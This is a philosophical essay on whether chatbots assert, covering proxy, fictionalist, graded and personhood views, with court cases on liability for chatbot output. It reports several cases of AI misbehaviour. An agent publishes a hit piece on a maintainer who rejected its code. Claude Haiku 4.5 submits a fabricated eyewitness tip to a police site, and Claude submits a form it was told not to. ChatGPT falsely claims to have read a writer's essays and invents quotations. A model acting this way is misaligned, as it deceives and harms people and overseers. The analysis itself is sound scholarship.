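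Almotahari partly anticipates this. He suggests that people owe discursive respect to those whom disrespect can harm, for example by making them "feel small", and he says that a language model with this vulnerability might be able to cooperate. So his argument, like Butlin and Viebahn's, depends on whether anything can be bad for a machine. He also uses "assertion" in a technical sense that excludes the remarks of very young children, so a chatbot that failed his test might still assert in the ordinary sense, as those children do. He accepts that chatbots may pass on knowledge in some other way, perhaps as reliable clocks or animal signals do.

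### Who answers in practice

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for what chatbots say, although philosophers still disagree about it. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had negligently misled him, and ordered it to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

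The ruling fills at least one of Löhr's gaps, since the airline owed a duty to Moffatt in particular and had to meet it. But this does not mean that the airline asserted what the chatbot printed, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having bitten anyone. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Munich court went further in 2026 and treated the summaries that Google's AI writes for search results as Google's own words. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision.

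American defamation suits have had mixed results. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Tedone (2026) emphasises that the statement reached only one person, who saw at once that it was false, and expects a similar claim to be hard to win in England, where claimants must show serious harm. The reasoning about warnings applies better to a sceptical journalist than to people who read only the summary at the top of a search page.

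Two suits against Google concern false statements with a potentially much larger audience. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to have Robby Starbuck's case dismissed. Meta had already settled a similar dispute with him, as Lambert notes in *Defamation in the AI Age*. In September, an Illinois judge allowed part of a suit by the author James Keene to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the complaint he filed in October. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's summaries wrongly cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that they still contained false claims about him in September 2026, long after he had told the company. If he is right, Google kept publishing false claims after being corrected, which would be a serious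 fault in any speaker.

Starbuck's case also raises the question of whose state of mind matters. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving this, which involves a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker". On Sparrow and Flenady's view, a chatbot's output about Google can't be testimony against the company, because the chatbot can't stand behind its words. The output could still be evidence, like an instrument reading, but only if chatbots are reliable about how their makers built them. Their explanations of their own answers give little reason to assume they are.

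All of these cases involved a company that could be sued. In early 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to a widely used software library. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* explains that the library had just begun to require a human contact who could take responsibility for each contribution, so Scott Shambaugh, who handled the request, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post attacking him. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, written by Shambaugh, described the agent's ownership as unknown. Until its operator later came forward, he had nobody to ask for a retraction. The attack doesn't show that the rejection was bad for the agent, because people often write angrily about rejection, and a model trained on their writing could produce such a post without having been harmed.

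Some academic institutions now also require a person who can explain the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a video for each 2027 submission in which an author explains the paper. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee justifies this requirement by saying that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A correct proof justifies its theorem even if nobody understands it, so the video is most plausibly meant to ensure that at least one author can answer for the paper. The check is imperfect because an author can rehearse an explanation, and viewers who find a gap in the argument can't question a recording.

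## Who is speaking: company, model or character

An author who explains a paper on video takes responsibility for its claims, even if a language model wrote most of the sentences. Some philosophers think that many talking machines are similar, in that a person or company asserts what the machine prints. They call this proxy assertion, an assertion that one party makes through another. People often act through others, and *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. If a company could speak through a chatbot in the same way, users would receive real assertions whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

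### Speaking through a machine

Nickel (2013) thinks that machines can do a good deal of talking while the responsibility lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". In his example, which Williams and Bayne describe, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the request is her father's and he is responsible for it.

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022) distinguishes a proxy, such as a spokesperson, from a recording. A spokesperson who announces that the city council approves the money for a new bus station isn't approving it herself, and may have voted against it. But unlike a recording, she is expected to understand what the council wants, or there would be little point in using her. Green and Michel therefore require a machine to have some mental capacities before it can be a proxy, though fewer than most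 theories of assertion require of a speaker. They replace Grice's intentions with objectives, partly because some kinds of intention seem to involve consciousness. On their account, a machine can believe that a marble is in the bowl if it represents the marble as being there, treats this as describing how things are, can tell marbles from dice, and can infer that the marble is not in the cup. An objective is a similar state that represents how things should be changed.

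One of their cases is a police department's system that issues traffic fines. Suppose it sends Tom a notice stating that he drove at 50 in a 30 zone. No officer has read the notice, but the department takes responsibility for whatever the system issues. The department is therefore claiming that Tom was speeding, and he has to take up any dispute with the department. This is plausible, since a minister who signs letters without reading them also asserts what they state. So the principal (the party a proxy speaks for) can make a claim without having thought of it.

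Arora (2024) extends the idea to machines in general, treating their outputs as assertions by the people who design or deploy them. Williams and Bayne point out that his account covers even talking clocks and thermometers.

### Nobody's claim, or the machine's own

Williams and Bayne object that most chatbot conversations have no obvious principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. Somebody chose the words of the recorded announcement "Please mind the gap", and when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, reads out a message from Tom's brother, the brother is speaking. But no person is directly involved when a chatbot composes an answer about a copper wire. The company behind it has not endorsed its answers in advance, and a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is roughly the opposite of an endorsement. If the company did assert every answer, it would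 contradict itself whenever the chatbot gave two users conflicting answers.

Supporters of the view can limit it to cases with a clear principal. Good candidates are an airline that sets up a chatbot to explain its fares and a user who has a chatbot draft a letter to her landlord, then reads and sends it. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that some supporters may welcome this limit. But the limited view leaves out the open-ended conversations that first made chatbots look like speakers.

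Their other objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who only reads out a script makes no assertion of her own, but one who chooses her words makes assertions about what her principal thinks. For example, a reporter might ask a council's spokesperson about parking charges and be told that the council opposes them. To answer, the spokesperson needs to understand the question and have a view about what the council thinks, and people can blame her if she made the answer up. A chatbot also chooses its words, and unlike someone reading a script, it can answer questions that nobody foresaw. If it is like the spokesperson, it needs the capacities that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

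Nickel's example suggests a partial answer. The girl chooses her own words and has to understand what flour is and what her father wants, but nobody holds her responsible for the purchase. A proxy may therefore need understanding without needing to be accountable. Green and Michel argue that some machines have beliefs and objectives, so they can accept the objection on those terms. The proxy view then supplies someone to answer for the claim, which is what machines most obviously lack, but only where a person or company is willing to take that role.

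### A false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several cases in which its models had done things they should not have done on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one from 18 July. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a tip about one.

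According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip read in part, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street from the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the page did not describe a perpetrator. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

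If the tip was a proxy assertion, the principal would have to be Anthropic, which set up the test. But nobody at the company meant to tell the police anything or had agreed to stand behind what the model wrote on other people's websites. The wording doesn't fit either, because the "I" in the tip was an eyewitness who didn't exist, whereas a spokesperson speaks for the council, which does. The police objected in particular that the system had presented an invention "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", in a statement quoted in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

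Suppose the father in Nickel's example had told his daughter to go to the shop and find something to do, without buying or breaking anything, and she had told the shopkeeper that she saw a thief. The father would be to blame for giving her poor instructions, but he would not have claimed that there was a thief. Anthropic is similarly responsible for the test, but when it told the police that the tip was false, it was correcting the record rather than retracting a claim of its own. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted, and calling the tip Anthropic's own testimony would do that.

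It is harder to decide whether the model asserted anything. A person who sent the same words would have lied to the police. Anthropic's explanation, which Novaknown quotes, is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". If so, Claude was more like an instructor who fills in a sample form for her class and mails it by accident. She has claimed nothing, although whoever opens it will reasonably think that somebody has. Anthropic also reports a related test in which Claude was told to stop before the final step but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This makes an innocent mistake more believable. But Haiku's task was to carry out the example tasks, not just draft them, so it may have submitted the tip deliberately. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the milder reading.

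### Make-believe speakers

If neither the company nor the machine asserts anything, the proxy view still has to explain why using an ordinary chatbot feels so much like being told things, and how people learn from it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, answers that users make believe that the chatbot is speaking.

He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. When children declare that the floor is lava, they are supposed to imagine lava wherever there is floor. The floor is what Walton calls a prop, an object whose real features determine what the players should imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. An actor could stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience would know to imagine a dagger. Walton also discusses cracks in a rock that happen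 to spell a story about three bears, which people could enjoy as a story although nobody wrote it. A traveller could use the ants' sentence about Chad in the same way.

Mallory holds that a chatbot's words are props in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where the town is. A user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso imagines that it tells her "Ouagadougou", and she learns the answer. Mallory compares chatbots with measuring devices and scientific models, which also give people knowledge without telling them anything.

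Mallory contrasts make-believe with delusion. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, yet she began typing to it and asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was startled, and thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory replies that it would be irrational to believe both that the program was an intelligent being and that it wasn't, but rational to believe that it wasn't while imagining that it was. He accepts that some users are deluded.

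Mallory also holds that the outputs are literally meaningless, and the case against that is fairly strong. But a fictionalist doesn't need that claim, because an actor's lines are meaningful and he still asserts nothing by speaking them.

A bigger difficulty is that many users don't seem to be pretending. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together wants to know, asks what the answer is based on and may be seriously hurt if it is wrong. Mallory could reply that make-believe need not feel like a game, since people talk about the Italian boot without noticing that they are imagining anything. That may be true of the person asking about medicines, but it cannot be true of people who don't know they are dealing with a machine. A detective who opened the Philadelphia tip would have been deceived into believing that a witness had written it, rather than making believe that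 one had.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a level with calculators. Mallory holds that there is no "metaphysically robust" difference between the two in their ability to perform speech acts, and that chatbots are simply better props. Williams and Bayne think there is a substantive difference, because a calculator can't defend its answers, and neither can the recalibrating thermometer.

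Mallory offers a partial reply by suggesting that the make-believe can teach users about a chatbot's "internal workings", much as a scientific model teaches people about whatever it models. Suppose a user imagines that a chatbot has confused two rivers with similar names, and correctly predicts its next mistake. The prediction succeeds because something inside the chatbot corresponds to the confusion, whereas imagining that a calculator is confused wouldn't help anyone predict what it does. A fictionalist can therefore agree that chatbots differ internally from calculators, and use the difference to explain why chatbots are better props for make-believe.

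Williams and Bayne answer that if scientific models are all make-believe in this sense, describing a person as a speaker would be a useful fiction too, and the contrast between real and fictional speakers no longer holds. A fictionalist could avoid this by comparing chatbots only with models that everybody knows to be false, such as those that treat planets as points. But astronomers can say what a planet has that a point lacks. If treating a chatbot as a speaker keeps predicting what it will do when users challenge it, the fictionalist must likewise say what a real speaker has that the chatbot lacks, which brings back the questions of belief, commitment and accountability. Fictionalism suits the agents of 2026 less well than it suits ELIZA, and Mallory himself limits it to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, allowing that later systems might really speak.

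### Three things called Claude

Suppose that some machine does make assertions of its own. The name "Claude" could then refer to at least three different speakers:

- The network, which is the set of numbers that training produced. A company runs the same network for a great many users at once.
- The conversation, which is one running exchange, made up of the text so far and the network's processing of it. An agent's work on a single task counts as a conversation too.
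- The character, which is the personality that the text presents, such as a helpful assistant with a certain name and manner.

Even in simple systems, the program can be distinguished from the character it plays. Mallory notes that ELIZA was a program, while DOCTOR was the psychotherapist it played. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a more complicated case, a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 ran under the name Atlas as an assistant to an invented safety team at Anthropic. Atlas found conflicting results in a safety evaluation, raised them with the team, and then decided to email Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If that email contained an assertion, the speaker might have been Opus 4.5, that particular run of it, or Atlas.

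A speaker must last long enough to defend a claim and withdraw it. If asserting also requires belief, or at least the capacity for it, the speaker should be whatever has the belief.

The network lasts for months or years and stores most of the information a chatbot can give about Chad. But it keeps no record of what it has produced for anyone, and a correction in one conversation normally leaves it unchanged. At any moment it may be producing both sides of a practice debate for a student and a fictional murderer's alibi for a novelist. Its sincere answers to different users also conflict, so it would be inconsistent even without these performances. If the network were the speaker and were committed to all its sincere answers, it would be entitled to very few of them.

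A conversation does better on both counts. When Tom argued with the chatbot about the wire, the claim, his challenge and the defence were all in one conversation, and a withdrawal could have been too. A conversation also contains grounds that the network lacks, such as the results of tests an agent has just run, which are only in the text of that run. The chatbot's beliefs about Chad do depend on the network, but a person's beliefs depend on her brain, and she is still the one who makes the assertion.

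Some evidence suggests that a model can tell which claims in a conversation are its own. Claude disowned the word that Lindsey inserted into its replies, and Google's Gemma readily gave up wrong answers that weren't its own. A speaker needs something like this ability to know which claims to defend, though neither result shows that a conversation has a self.

Otto, who will be dead before morning, can still tell the walker that the bridge is safe, which weakens the obvious objection that most conversations are over in minutes. A chatbot user can also often reopen an old conversation weeks later and challenge what it contains. A harder problem is that some services let a user switch to a different model halfway through a conversation. The new network then has the record of an earlier claim without the internal states that produced it, so whatever answers for the claim is no longer what believed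 it. An official who takes over a colleague's files is in a similar position. She can defend or withdraw what the office has told people, but the beliefs behind it were her colleague's.

The speaker might instead be the character, which can outlast any one network. Anthropic has given the name Claude to a long series of networks, and its constitution counts as sincere only what Claude puts forward in its own voice, as though the character were the speaker. But a merely fictional character, such as Sherlock Holmes, can't believe or defend anything outside the story. Even if Claude's character isn't fictional, because training has given the network a real and stable set of dispositions, that doesn't make the character the speaker. A strict teacher's classroom manner is also a real and stable set of dispositions, but it is the teacher who tells the class that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad.

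Character helps decide which outputs count as assertions. A murderer in a user's story has different aims and opinions from the assistant, so nobody is committed to the truth of his alibi. Atlas may be little more than a new name for the same assistant, with instructions to be honest, so what it wrote in an email would be a much better candidate for a sincere claim. People can also continue the conversation after a role ends and question the chatbot about what it produced in the role, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

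| Candidate | How long it lasts | Can it defend or withdraw a particular claim? | Does it hold the belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Until the company retires it | No, since it has no record of the claim | It stores general knowledge but nothing from the conversation |
| Conversation | Usually minutes, longer if someone reopens it | Yes, while it can continue | Yes, if anything in the machine does, by means of the network |
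| Character | Across many conversations and networks | Only in a conversation | Not apart from a conversation |

The conversation is the best of the three, but it fits the Philadelphia tip poorly. The tip ended "Please contact me if this information is relevant", but the model had left the name and contact fields blank, and the witness described in the tip had never existed. An anonymous human informant can't be reached either, but he still exists, can be ashamed and may come forward. By the time Anthropic read its logs, the run that produced the tip had been over for ten weeks, and other copies of Haiku 4.5 were answering other people's questions with no trace of it.

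If each conversation is a separate speaker, a chatbot that calls Tom's wire copper today and aluminium tomorrow has not contradicted itself, and a withdrawal in one conversation is complete even if the chatbot repeats the claim in the next. Companies might find these results convenient, but users would find them strange, because they trust a new conversation based on how Claude or ChatGPT has done in earlier ones.

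When Nadia tells Tom something about the wire, she makes the claim, believes it, remembers it the next day and loses his trust if she was careless. With a chatbot, the conversation makes the claim, but the reputation belongs to the network or the product. This split doesn't necessarily rule out assertion. A traveller trusts a railway clerk she has never met largely because of the railway. But the railway also trains its clerks, keeps them to a timetable and sends someone to apologise when they get it wrong. A company could likewise supervise its chatbot's conversations and answer for their mistakes without being the speaker in any of them.

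## Whether assertion comes in degrees

In place of the proxy view and fictionalism, Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are partway to being speakers.

Williams and Bayne compare learning to talk with learning to walk. A child who takes a few hesitant steps and sits down is not quite a walker, and it seems pointless to argue about whether she is one. Similarly, a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day seems to be doing much the same as her older brother, who says that they went to the zoo. But she has only some of an adult asserter's abilities, and those only partly. For instance, she may reliably shout "dino!" at pictures of dinosaurs but have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter. The proxy view and fictionalism don't fit her case, since nobody is speaking through her and her parents aren't pretending that she can talk.

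They think that chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mixture of abilities.

| Condition | Toddler | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Partial, sometimes confused | Partial, but often firmer than the toddler's |
| Belief and intention | Uncertain, perhaps in between | States that work somewhat like beliefs and intentions |
| Awareness of the hearer's mind | Limited but growing fast | Brittle, with some sensitivity to what the hearer needs |
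| Grasp of the norms | Rudimentary | Closer to an adult's |
| Openness to sanctions | Learns from correction, but loses little by being wrong | May respond to correction, but loses nothing by being wrong |

Williams and Bayne suspect that a toddler is closer to full assertion than a chatbot is, but they take no firm view. On their account, many objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots meet a condition for assertion partly rather than fully.

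The comparison overlooks the toddler's future. Parents correct her partly because she will remember, and because in a few years she will have to answer for what she says. A chatbot doesn't mature in this way through conversation. The transition Williams and Bayne have in mind runs from answerphones, which assert nothing, to the most sophisticated machines of the distant future, so "proto" describes a chatbot's place among machines rather than a stage in its own development.

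### Half a bet

Green and Michel object to the idea of partial speech acts. They are responding to Nickel, who wrote in one place that existing machines were speakers "to at least a limited degree" and in another "to a substantial degree". They complain that neither phrase settles whether the machines perform speech acts, since "promising, asserting, appointing and betting are qualitative rather than quantitative notions". The size of a bet can vary, for example, but a person either makes a bet or doesn't.

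An ability can come in degrees without the act itself coming in degrees. A novice archer may hit the target only once in ten attempts, but that hit is as complete as a champion's. Similarly, a toddler might only sometimes manage to assert something, but make a complete assertion whenever she does. Williams and Bayne mostly describe the capacity for assertion as graded, and Green and Michel could accept that while insisting that each utterance either is an assertion or isn't.

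However, an all-or-nothing act can still have borderline cases. If someone at an auction half raises her hand, there may be no fact about whether she made a bid, though nobody would call it half a bid. "Zoo!" could be a borderline assertion in the same way. That seems the best way to understand proto-assertion, and it gives Williams and Bayne most of what they want without requiring assertion to come in degrees.

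A harder problem is whether every condition is necessary. Butlin and Viebahn's account implies that having interests is, so a chatbot that met every other condition perfectly would still not assert anything, even to a small degree. On Williams and Bayne's view, a speaker can lack any one of the conditions and still assert to some degree. The toddler example supports them only up to a point. She loses little when people stop believing her, but things can go well or badly for her, so a defender of the stricter view could say that she already has the interests it requires.

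How to classify the self-recalibrating thermometer depends on the same choice. Williams and Bayne think it deserves the name "proto-asserter" far less than a young child does, because it has so few of the features of assertion. This is reasonable if the conditions work like symptoms. But "proto-asserter" then covers a wide range of machines, so a user who learns that a chatbot is one still needs to know which features it lacks.

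### Several conceptions of assertion

On this account, assertion is a single thing, and chatbots fall short of it. Marsili argues instead, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, that there are several conceptions of assertoric force and that machines' utterances satisfy each to a different degree. For example, a chatbot's reply might do well as a contribution to the common ground but badly as a commitment. This would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense but not in another. When human adults speak, an utterance that satisfies one conception nearly always satisfies the others, so nobody had much reason to separate them.

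Pluralism of this kind can end a dispute. A botanist who calls a tomato a fruit and a cook who calls it a vegetable have nothing left to argue about once they have explained what they mean. But pluralism doesn't settle which conception of assertion matters to a particular user. A reliable contribution to the common ground may be enough if she wants a quick fact, but she will want a commitment if she might later need to complain.

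Leighton traces the disagreement to rival theories of meaning. Followers of Grice exclude language models because the models lack the right intentions. Philosophers who base meaning on causal contact with the world disagree about whether a model can inherit that contact from people's writing. Those who base it on biological function disagree about whether an artefact's function will do instead. Leighton recommends setting these disputes aside and asking in what senses, and for what purposes, a model takes part in language. Suppose a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and explains that she meant Paris, Texas. A chatbot can apologise and describe the Texan town instead. It has then responded to what she typed, accepted a correction and repaired a misunderstanding, and Leighton regards this as enough for genuine participation.

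This starting point is less neutral than it seems. A follower of Grice could accept every detail of the exchange about Paris and still describe it as a person making good use of a machine. The two sides agree on a great deal, and the recommendation is more useful for finding out what they agree on.

Leighton also holds that one difference is not a matter of degree. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its behaviour to norms, while a norm-responsible speaker recognises that they bind her and treats her claims as her own. Language models are only norm-sensitive. Giving a chatbot a memory doesn't make it norm-responsible, because retrieving an old statement is different from treating it as one's own. If a model concludes in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, nothing prompts it to reconcile the two.

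Yet the evidence for this difference in kind does come in degrees. A system with a memory might notice and resolve 10% of its contradictions, or 90%, and each improvement would weaken the case that it doesn't own its claims. Leighton could reply that such a system would only be more norm-sensitive, but then a failure to reconcile contradictions was never good evidence that ownership was missing. Leighton describes the gap as conceptual and says better training won't close it, but also limits the analysis to current kinds of model. This leaves open what a different kind of machine would have to do to close the gap.

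### Theories made for human speakers

Perhaps chatbots fall short only because philosophers wrote their theories with people in mind. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what would make it true that SmartCredit has taken a stand on whether Lucie is a high risk. They predict that existing theories of assertion will prove "parochial", too closely tied to human beings, and that philosophers who abstract from the human details will find a notion of assertion that fits machines.

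They don't carry out this project, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. As a guide, though, they suggest expecting assertion to be whatever kind of act gives its audience the most knowledge.

Williams and Bayne reply that someone has to produce the revised theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. Including more things is not enough. A definition of flying based on lift is better than one that requires flapping wings because it explains how both birds and aeroplanes stay up. But concepts can also improve by becoming narrower. English speakers once called whales and starfish "fish", and zoologists learned more by leaving them out. A successful abstract theory of assertion would have to explain something about both human speakers and machines, such as why hearers ask for reasons and expect retractions. The suggestion about knowledge doesn't obviously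 do this. Clocks and footprints also give people knowledge, and a theory that counted them as asserting would erase the distinction between being a source of information and telling somebody something.

In a later book, *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that no revision is needed before accepting that chatbots assert. They start from what they take to be plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. When a critic objects that assertion requires something ChatGPT lacks, such as a concept of truth, they are willing to reverse the argument and say that ChatGPT does assert, so if assertion requires a concept of truth, ChatGPT has one.

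This can be a legitimate way to argue. If detectives have Smith's signed confession that he shot Jones, they should conclude that he had a gun. If their only evidence is that Smith owed Jones money, and a careful search finds no gun, they should begin to doubt that he shot Jones. As Cappelen and Dever acknowledge, whether to accept the conclusion or doubt the premise depends on which claim has the better support.

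Everyone can see that ChatGPT prints suitable sentences after questions. This is good evidence that something in the machine handles questions well, and so for some kind of understanding. It is much weaker evidence that the machine is committed to its answers or has anything to lose, because an actor can also give a suitable reply to another actor's question, and supporters of the proxy view and fictionalism expect the same behaviour that Cappelen and Dever observe.

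The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, accepts that language models' outputs are meaningful but denies that they are assertions, because their norm "is plausibility not truth". Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and careless and make things up, yet nobody concludes that people don't aim at truth. This is a fair defence against the charge that errors alone disqualify chatbots. Cappelen and Dever also argue that models acquire the aim from their training, since the people who wrote most of the text were trying to write truths. But the text also contains novels, advertisements and propaganda, so fine-tuning for correctness is a better reason to think that chatbots aim at truth.

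### Only persons can assert

The computational linguist David Schlangen (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* sets out two arguments that share the premise that assertion requires personhood. One adds that language models are not persons and concludes that they don't assert. The other adds that they do assert and concludes that they are persons. Schlangen accepts the first. Anyone who reversed it, as Cappelen and Dever might, would have to infer that ChatGPT is a person from the fact that it answers questions, which is weak evidence that it is one. They would do better to deny that assertion requires personhood.

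Schlangen bases that requirement on commitment, which exists only if breaking it could have consequences for whoever made it. Other people can sanction a human being, who has reasons to care what happens to her because she has one body, has to keep herself alive and can't be replaced from a backup. Developers can copy, store and restore a chatbot. Someone who hears an assertion is entitled to believe it and can refer any challenge back to the speaker. Someone who reads a chatbot's output may believe it too, but without that entitlement, because nobody can enforce anything against the machine. Schlangen concludes that chatbots produce only "loose talk", and that people who mistake it for assertion end up "holding the buck" when someone challenges what they have repeated.

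He finds some of the obvious remedies inadequate. Users can abandon a chatbot that gives bad answers, and its developer can retrain it, but this holds the chatbot accountable only for its answers overall, not for any particular claim. Having the chatbot cite sources doesn't help either, since the citations are as unreliable as the claims. But this is true only until the user looks up the source, which she can often do.

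Some of the differences Schlangen lists don't seem relevant. If Nadia learned that doctors could restore her from a perfect stored copy after an accident, she could still assert that the wire is copper. The relevant difference is whether she has reasons to care about what happens to her. This is very close to Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that a speaker have interests, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. Schlangen's claim about entitlement is also too strong, since the hiker with the unmarked compass was entitled to believe it. He is more convincing about responsibility, which the hiker can't pass to the compass.

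His requirements have also become harder for machines to meet. His earlier paper *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) distinguished systems that merely conform to norms from speakers who help maintain them. It allowed that a system would go some way towards more meaningful language if it kept its norms coherent, explained itself and reacted to corrections. Chatbots have since made progress on explaining and reacting. In 2025 he added that taking part in norms depends on people recognising one another as persons, and that a machine will lack something however well it imitates a person's behaviour. On this view the toddler, who is already a person, differs in kind from the chatbot, whatever their scores in the table.

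### What hearers may infer, demand and rely on

Much of Williams and Bayne's disagreement with Schlangen would disappear if they all stopped using the word "assertion". Both sides think that chatbots produce informative sentences and respond to challenges, and neither thinks that current chatbots can be sanctioned in the way adults can. Whether to call what chatbots produce "proto-assertion" or "loose talk" is largely a matter of emphasis.

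Almotahari suggests where a real disagreement might remain. He quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn from it in the same way. Someone could grant that the computer has no beliefs and call its announcement a "quasi-assertion". The dispute is substantive if passengers gain knowledge from the two announcements in different ways, but otherwise critics who deny that the computer asserts are right only about a word.

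Assertion may come in degrees in at least one respect. If a pharmacist and a chatbot are each right 99 times in 100 about whether two medicines are safe together, a customer who knows only their records has equally good reason to believe either. But when the pharmacist says flatly that the medicines are safe, the customer can also infer that the pharmacist was sure enough to stake her reputation on this answer and saw no need to look it up. The pharmacist's flat answers are therefore likely to be more reliable than her hesitant ones. A chatbot's flat answers support the same inference only if its wording varies with its reliability. Researchers can measure whether it does without deciding whether the answers count as assertions. Chatbots often guess confidently, which suggests that the inference is often unsafe.

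Hearers also make demands of speakers. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It printed that it would judge them by reading them "the same way an editor or agent would", and later called one "stunning", but it had not retrieved any of them. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was and quoted lines she had never written. It then printed, "I owe you a full, honest response here", and gave an explanation that was also partly false. Guinzburg would have been entitled to an honest explanation from a human assistant. People could still disagree about whether ChatGPT owed her one, or only its maker did, or nobody did, whatever words they used to describe the exchange.

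How much this matters depends on how soon a user can check. Stone and Stojnić also mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 suggested almost a dozen camps, all real, and he enrolled them in one. If a camp had not existed, he would have found out when he tried to book it. Schlangen similarly argues that a claim to have found the correct solution does less harm when a test soon follows. A patient who follows wrong advice about her medicines may not find out for years, and by then she will want someone to take responsibility for it.

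Leighton assigns that responsibility to developers, to the businesses that deploy chatbots and to users, according to the choices each made. A legislature could write such a rule now, and give Guinzburg a right to an explanation from the company, without settling whether ChatGPT had asserted anything. The rule would give the company a reason to make its chatbot's unhedged statements more reliable than its hedged ones, though it would not by itself make them so.
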